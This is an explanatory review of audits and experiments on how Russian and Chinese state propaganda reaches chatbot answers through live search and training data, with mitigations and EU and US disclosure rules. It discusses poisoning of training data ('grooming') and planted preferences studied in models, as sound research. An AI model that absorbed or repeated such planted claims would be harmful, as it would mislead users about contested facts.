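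The chatbots NPR tested debunked about 75% of the stories, compared with 48% in NewsGuard's 2025 audit. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's questions were leading or malign, whereas NPR's were half neutral and half leading. Chatbots may have improved in the 16 months between the two tests, but NPR's easier questions could account for part of the difference.

Asking for sources can also raise the number of citations. FDD ended every question with "Cite your sources", and Alyukov and colleagues asked for a list of links. A user who doesn't ask may get fewer links, or none.

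### Language and sample size

Russian-language answers in the Latvian study cited hostile-state sources almost nine times as often as Latvian-language answers did. A comparison with the 2026 Swedish election found a rate of 20.9% in Russian. ISD found little difference between languages, with Russian sources in 12 of 60 answers in Spanish and Italian and 9 of 60 in French and German, but it didn't test Russian, so the results are compatible. NPR tested only English, as did Alyukov and colleagues, so their low failure rates may not apply to Russian speakers. Waight and colleagues also found a gap between Chinese and English answers, which is another reason for caution about generalizing from English.

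Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, the preprint of their study, criticise earlier audits for using few questions, choosing them opaquely and neglecting uncertainty. The number of answers can make a small audit look more precise than it is. The usual margin of error for a percentage is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the measured share and n is the number of independent observations. If NewsGuard's 450 answers were all independent, the margin would be about 4 percentage points. But answers about the same story tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, there would be only 15 independent observations, and the margin would be 24 points. The right margin is between these two. For 6,000 questions and a rate of 10%, the margin is less than one point.

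Alyukov and colleagues' result is just as fragile, because each of their questions accounts for 32 of the 416 answers. One more question that fooled every chatbot every time would have raised the rate from 5% to about 12%. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) was much smaller. It put four questions to five chatbots, four of which cited Russian-funded or pro-Kremlin sites. This shows that such citations happen, but twenty answers are far too few to estimate how often.

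Greene and Shapiro say earlier work overstated the problem mainly because it lacked scale. The selection of questions is a more likely cause, since a small sample makes a result noisier but doesn't push it in one direction. Alyukov and colleagues also had a small sample, and they got one of the lowest rates.

A ranking of chatbots also depends on what researchers count. In Greene and Shapiro's audit, Gemini cited no Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with Kremlin positions. In ISD's audit a year earlier, ChatGPT had cited more Russian sources than any other chatbot tested.

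### Grooming or data voids?

Researchers disagree about why chatbots use Pravda pages. The grooming explanation is that the network floods the web so that models will learn or retrieve its stories. The data-void explanation is that chatbots use such pages when they find nothing better, whatever the publisher intended.

Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that successful grooming should produce Pravda citations on many kinds of question. They found none in 96 answers to general questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, 14 in 160 answers about NewsGuard's stories, and 20 in 160 answers about claims found only in Pravda articles, such as that Armenia has 13 Pentagon laboratories. This fits the data-void explanation, but Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 citations, Grok six, and ChatGPT and Gemini none, so the finding is mostly about one product.

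The other audits also offer little evidence that Pravda has flooded chatbots' sources. ISD found only two links to the network in 300 answers. In the Latvian study, Pravda accounted for 1% of the hostile-state citations, and exposure to hostile sources did not rise before the election, although a campaign aimed at voters might have raised it. These figures concern live search, so they can't show whether Pravda text has affected training.

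The data-void explanation also fits the Latvian study poorly, because hostile-state sources appeared there most often on well-documented topics. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to how the assistants retrieve Russian-language pages. Data voids also don't easily explain ISD's finding that nearly a quarter of the answers about Ukrainian military recruitment cited Russian state-attributed sources, since recruitment has had plenty of news coverage.

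Citations and false answers may have different causes, which would explain part of this conflict. An assistant that searches in Russian may find many state media pages on a famous subject, along with enough other information to answer correctly. On an obscure subject, it may find only the false story. Blocked access could also matter. FDD cites a BuzzStream study in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from fetching their pages for answers, which is separate from blocking them for training. A chatbot can therefore find little about a subject that is well covered on the web.

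Grooming and data voids can also work together. Inventing an event creates a data void, because no reliable outlet has reported on it. The Talarico video benefited from such a void for about a day. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids but doubt that Pravda does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

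There is some evidence that pro-Kremlin propagandists intend to influence AI models. Axios reports that John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark doesn't establish what Pravda's operators intend, and intent wouldn't prove that they had succeeded.

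Data voids affect ordinary search engines too. NPR counted a search as a failure if the only relevant results on the first page repeated the false story uncritically. By that measure, search engines failed more often than chatbots but less often than the AI summaries that appear above search results. The AI answers and the search results linked to state-controlled and state-aligned sites at largely similar rates. FDD reports some exceptions, including a question about casualties in Ukraine for which Claude cited Pravda, while the first 100 Google results contained no Pravda page. But Claude uses Brave's search engine, so the difference may come more from the search engines than from Claude.

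### Changing only the retrieved pages

Unlike a researcher auditing a chatbot, Li and colleagues controlled which pages the model read in their experiment on disputed territories. They used numerical representations of meaning to find the state media articles closest in meaning to each question, then gave those articles to the model. The model stayed the same, so any systematic change in its answers came from the articles.

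The study compared answers without retrieval to answers based on Wikipedia, state media in English, or state media in each country's own language. The articles came either from the country whose language the question was in or from all the claimants together. Across four models, this made 16 combinations for state media. Factuality, measured as agreement with Wikipedia, fell in eight, stayed about the same in six and rose in two.

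Retrieving Wikipedia raised factuality in seven of eight combinations and left it unchanged in the other. This is partly due to the test's design, because Wikipedia supplied both the retrieved pages and the answer key. Comparing state media retrieval with no retrieval is fairer, and it still shows that state media can make a model wrongly answer questions it would otherwise get right.

English-language state media had the largest effect on bias. When Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R were given only English articles from the country whose language the question was in, bias exceeded 100%, meaning that agreement with Wikipedia was more than twice as high in the controlling country's language as in the other claimants' languages. English articles aimed at foreigners may be more one-sided, or slanted text may influence models more when it is in English, but the experiment can't separate these causes.

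Pooling articles from all the claimants made every model's answers more consistent across languages. Real chatbots can usually find independent reporting too, so the experiment probably overstates how much state media influence answers in ordinary searches. It more closely resembles a search in a language where one government's outlets dominate.

### What the audits show about training data

Very little in these audits can be traced to training. Alyukov and colleagues, Maristany de las Casas and NPR all tested chatbots that could search the web, and none of them reports asking the same questions with search off. The failure rates therefore don't prove whether a model's training data was clean or contaminated. Even if the rate is low, the model may have learned something false that search corrected by turning up a fact check.

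Alyukov and colleagues' evidence against grooming also mainly concerns search. They ran their test on April 22, 2025, and the two Pravda stories they cite as templates for their most specific questions had appeared only that February and March. The chatbots are very unlikely to have trained on those articles, although they may have trained on older versions of the laboratory story, which had been online for years. A model trained later could respond differently.

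Visible citations may not explain all the false answers that Alyukov and colleagues found. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 but never cited a Pravda site. It may have retrieved one without citing it, found the claim elsewhere, learned it in training or guessed. The researchers consider guessing unlikely because several chatbots supported the same false claims. But the questions asked for a yes or a no, so two chatbots that guess will often agree by chance.

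GDI tested a blocklist by excluding 191 sites from Claude's searches. The number of answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to 1, but the number that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 of 34 in the other. Other websites may have carried the same claims, or the model may have accepted the premise of the question. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect on agreement.

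Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that he and others had found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once the articles are in the training data. His working paper also reports more inaccurate answers where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. NPR found a similar pattern in Claude, which cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. This correlation doesn't show that the sources caused the failures, because an obscure subject could lead to both poor sources and a poor answer.

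An automated audit like Greene and Shapiro's could measure much more of this with little extra work. Researchers could divide the questions into those about claims that circulated before a model's training cutoff and those about claims that appeared afterwards, and ask each one with search on and off. With search off, the rate of false answers about older claims would be an upper limit on how often the model states falsehoods it learned in training, since some of those answers would be guesses. The rate for newer claims with search off would show roughly how often it guesses.

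## Ways to reduce the effect and what they cost

Developers can act against unreliable sources at any stage, from choosing training pages to generating the answer. Researchers have measured the effect on truthfulness for only a few of these options. Most of the relevant experiments are about other problems, such as toxic language or biological weapons.

### Leaving websites out

FineWeb's pipeline already drops pages from a list of adult sites, so a developer could exclude RT by adding its domain to the list. This would remove little English text, since all state-controlled media together made up only 0.18% of English pages in the mid-2025 crawl. The share is higher in smaller languages, at 5.8% of pages in Khmer and 10.4% in Uyghur. Exclusion can also remove the wrong outlets. A developer who excluded everything that Li and colleagues label "state controlled" would lose Radio Free Asia's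 critical reporting on Beijing along with China's own media.

Lists of unreliable sites need similar care. Fewer than half of the domains that Loth and colleagues compiled are classed as fake, conspiracy or unreliable. The rest are mostly "mixed" sites, but they include 94 satirical ones and eight that fact-checkers generally consider reliable. Such lists also lag behind new sites. Among the domains with a known registration date, the median age was 14 years and the youngest was about 11 months old, so a list like this would miss the newest sites of a propaganda network that keeps registering domains.

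A milder option is down-weighting, in which the model trains on a site's pages less often. Loth and colleagues give each domain a credibility score from 0 to 1 that could set the weight. But a site's popularity and age also raise its score, though neither makes its articles more accurate.

The biggest weakness of any domain list is that it misses the large amount of propaganda on other sites. In the Chinese corpus that Waight and colleagues searched, excluding every government domain and known mainland news site would discard about 14 million documents to remove about 380,000 with state-coordinated wording. The share of documents with such wording would fall only from 1.64% to 1.56%. Some of the other discarded pages may contain propaganda that the researchers' collections lacked, but this is still a lot of text to lose for such a small reduction. Deduplication doesn't solve the problem.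 If the developer blocks rt.com first, as FineWeb's order of steps implies, deduplication still keeps a copy of each RT article reprinted on another site.

Partial exclusion helps least in a data void. Suppose 2,000 pages cover an obscure laboratory, and 1,800 of them repeat a false story. If half of the false pages are on blocked sites, 900 remain alongside 200 accurate ones, so 82% of the remaining pages are false. The developer would have to remove 1,600 of the 1,800 false pages to leave equal numbers of false and accurate ones. Even with equal numbers, the models that Churina and colleagues trained often gave false answers.

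### Removing copied text

Text matching can find copies of known propaganda articles on any site. The developer compares every document with a collection of these articles and removes any document that is similar enough. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes a model more truthful. The deletion experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues suggests that the developer would have to remove near-copies too, because models could still recite many passages when only the exact copies were deleted from their training data.

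Looser matching removes a larger amount of accurate reporting, including fact checks that quote a hoax. At the threshold Waight and colleagues used, a developer would lose up to 24% of the pages on some Chinese political subjects.

Developers could try to train a classifier to distinguish pages that spread a claim from pages that discuss it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes HarmFormer, a classifier for harmful web content trained on 253,000 labelled samples. For each of five kinds of harm, it labels a page safe, toxic or "topical", which means the page deals with a harmful subject without being toxic. It catches 81% of toxic pages, and 88% of the pages it flags as toxic are toxic, so filtering with it would also remove about 11 other pages for every 81 toxic ones. False news would be harder to catch, because a false report can have the same subject, tone and layout as a true one.

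### Does a model need to have read propaganda?

A model trained without propaganda may be worse at recognising it, though the evidence for this comes from research on toxic text. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) cites earlier findings that removing toxic pages from pretraining data made models worse at identifying toxicity and lowered their scores on most kinds of question answering. For the paper itself, researchers pretrained models on C4 mixed with varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan. After pretraining, models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic output. But when the researchers then steered the models away from toxic output, those trained on more 4chan text, up to a threshold amount, ended up less toxic.

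*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports better results from filtering. The researchers removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data, and the resulting model lacked the unwanted knowledge even after someone tampered with it. Filtering out toxic text has not given such lasting protection. The paper hypothesizes that filtering works against knowledge but not against propensities, meaning general tendencies such as rudeness. A model can be rude without the kind of precise knowledge it would need to explain a laboratory procedure.

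If this also holds for news, filtering should work better against specific false claims than against slant. A model that wasn't trained on RT's story about a particular laboratory can't recall it, but it could learn to describe a government favourably from thousands of unrelated pages. The model could still agree with the story if a question suggests it, and might not recognise it as a known hoax when it appears in search results. These experiments dealt with toxicity and biological threats, so they don't show whether removing false news makes a model more truthful. No published experiment seems to have tested this by removing disinformation-prone sites from a realistic pretraining corpus.

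Filters can have unintended side effects. When Stranisci and Hardmeier applied a common list of banned words to web pages, the list removed 4.2% of the sentences mentioning Western women and 2.3% of those mentioning Western men. A developer filtering out propaganda would need to check for similar losses, for example in reporting on the countries the propaganda is about.

### Labelling, adding and correcting

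Labelling each page with its website during training keeps the text in the training data, so the model can still learn what propaganda looks like. In the experiments so far, such labels sped up learning, but explicit warnings that a source was unreliable did not stop models from absorbing its claims. Labels also give the wrong source for copied articles.

Developers can fill a data void by adding accurate text. In the laboratory example, adding 1,600 accurate pages would balance the false ones just as effectively as removing 1,600 false pages. That is a lot of writing about one laboratory, but only 0.7% of the 238,000 Turkmen pages in FineWeb-2. Some developers already add text in smaller languages. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) mentions that the training data for Bielik, a Polish model, includes the Silesian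 and Kashubian Wikipedias. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the company uses AI models to generate text for languages and subjects where specialised data is scarce. Generated text is cheap to produce, but if the model writing it has learned a false story, the text it generates can repeat that story.

The wording of the added text probably matters. Mayne and colleagues found that models can learn a claim from documents that call it false, so a page that explains what a laboratory does may be safer than one that keeps repeating the accusation to deny it. But Tian and Rizoiu's model rarely produced the false claim about arson arrests after they trained it on corrected versions of the bushfire posts, so corrected text doesn't always backfire. Nobody seems to have measured how much accurate text a small language would need.

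Post-training can correct a model without rebuilding its corpus. Even ordinary post-training removed most of the planted preference in the larger models that Graf and colleagues trained, but not in the models that Zhang and colleagues trained. Post-training may work better in the language of the propaganda, as it did when Waight and colleagues translated their examples into Chinese. Targeted correction requires developers to know which claims to correct. Tian and Rizoiu also found that training on the truth could restore a model's direct answers but not the decisions that depended on them.

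### Blocking sites in live search

A blocklist for live search is easier to change than a training corpus because changes take effect without retraining. In GDI's test, the blocklist kept the listed sites out of almost all answers but did not clearly change how often Claude agreed with the claims, perhaps because other sites also carried them.

Blocking also takes sources away from people who have good reason to read them, such as a journalist studying Russian propaganda. GDI accepts that chatbots can cite state-aligned sites if they name the source and add context. In its tests, Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, compared with 20% for Mistral Large. When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the village of Volnoye, the answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact. A developer who relies on warnings instead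 of blocking would have to ensure that they appear every time.

### Who decides which outlets are unreliable?

Most of these remedies need someone to judge sources. The case for using ratings is mainly practical, since nobody can check billions of pages one by one, and raters such as NewsGuard publish their criteria. A developer who ignores ratings and takes whatever crawlers are allowed to collect gets a corpus tilted towards unreliable news sites, because reliable ones ban crawlers far more often.

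American conservatives accuse NewsGuard and similar raters of marking outlets down for their politics. NewsGuard replies that its nine criteria are apolitical and that it applies them the same way to outlets on the left and the right. A difference in average scores between left and right outlets can't settle the argument, because it could come from biased raters or from a real difference in accuracy. A better test would have politically mixed groups check random articles from each outlet without knowing who published them. Even then, some criteria would be open to dispute, such as what counts as egregiously misleading.

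The US government has taken the critics' side. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents from NewsGuard. It also allowed two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, to merge only if they agreed not to steer advertising away from publishers because of the publishers' political views. NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026, arguing that the agency had violated its right to free speech. This dispute is about advertising, but an executive order of July 2025 tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A developer who excluded partisan outlets because of a contested rating might have to defend that choice to government customers.

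Exclusion from training data is also harder for a publisher to challenge than a lost advertising contract, because the publisher may never find out that it was excluded. A narrower list would avoid some of the conflict. GDI proposes excluding sites that investigators have attributed to hostile states, which would cover the Pravda network but not American partisan sites. This would not remove false stories from domestic outlets.

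### What developers have to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), developers must list the top 10% of domains from which their own crawlers collected text, ranked by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

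The template treats Common Crawl as a public dataset, so a developer who uses it has to name the dataset but not the websites in it. The main route by which propaganda is known to enter open corpora is therefore exempt from the list of domains. If the listing rules applied to a crawl like C4, which Google made from Common Crawl, even a small company's list would include RT, Breitbart and VDARE, because all three ranked among C4's 1,000 largest sites.

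The template also doesn't require developers to give the exact mix of their sources or disclose pages that a chatbot fetches while answering. It covers blocklists only as a way of removing illegal content. Its main purpose is to help people enforce their legal rights, especially copyright, although the Commission also mentions researchers studying the risks of a dataset.

The duty to publish summaries of training data took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and models already on the market have until August 2027. By January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found summaries for only four models, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that was not labelled as a summary. In answer to whether public data had been used in training, Microsoft wrote that it follows laws on personal information.

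Providers began publishing more summaries in August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to need one but have none. The tracker grades how clear, complete and usable each summary is, but doesn't assess how reliable the training data are.

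| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The summaries contain almost no information about news sources. The lab reviewed 39 of them in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl but not which crawls, so outsiders can't look up the pages. In its evaluation of *Claude Opus 5*, the lab wrote that Anthropic's summary also names no dataset except Common Crawl and describes the crawled content in too little detail.

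OpenAI's September 2026 summary for GPT-6 Astra answers the question about domains by listing types of site, including research repositories, government resources, "community and general-interest sites" and "region-specific portals". It doesn't mention news, but news sites could fall under several of these headings, so the omission doesn't show that OpenAI excluded them from the training data. The summary also gives about March 2013 as the start date for the crawled data, more than two years before OpenAI existed, so either someone else collected the earliest text or the dates refer to something other than the crawling.

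The summary does describe two ways OpenAI already excludes websites. It uses a US government list of piracy markets as a signal for leaving out sites that repeatedly infringe copyright. It also takes steps to honor opt-outs from its crawler, GPTBot, when it uses public web datasets. Because reliable news sites ban GPTBot much more often than unreliable ones, the second method probably removes mostly reliable journalism. OpenAI's partnerships, which can include access to archives, may restore some of it.

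Regulators have so far concentrated on copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that in August 2026 the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with European copyright rules. It contacted developers that had not published a summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. None of this requires a company to disclose how it handles unreliable news.

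California has a similar law, AB 2013, which requires high-level summaries of training datasets. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI asked a federal appeals court in November to stop the state from enforcing the law against it. The court had not published a decision by 28 November.

A fuller list of sources might include rt.com, but it wouldn't show whether the developer kept the site's articles on purpose, down-weighted them or never considered the matter. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that disclosure won't make companies accountable while the practices, standards and reasons behind their datasets stay hidden. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticise current rules in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* for paying too little attention to research on which disclosures work.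 Apertus is more open, so researchers can search much of its training text themselves.

### EU sanctions on RT and Sputnik

The EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The ban forbids companies to broadcast the outlets' content in the EU, including over the internet, or to help others do so, but it doesn't mention training data. Showing an RT article to a chatbot user in Paris is close to distributing it. The ban less clearly covers copying the article into a private corpus, which appears to be legally unsettled. The sanctions haven't kept RT out of open corpora. FineWeb, which anyone in the EU can download, contains more than 100,000 RT articles.

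Companies don't apply the ban consistently to live answers either. Reporters Without Borders (RSF) tested chatbots in June and August 2026. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok retrieved headlines, links and word-for-word excerpts from the sanctioned outlets when asked. Google's Gemini and Mistral's Vibe did so only after repeated requests. Only Meta AI refused, which RSF takes as proof that compliance is technically possible. The tests don't measure what the models learned from RT in training. RSF has asked the EU to investigate OpenAI and to begin infringement proceedings over the other chatbots.
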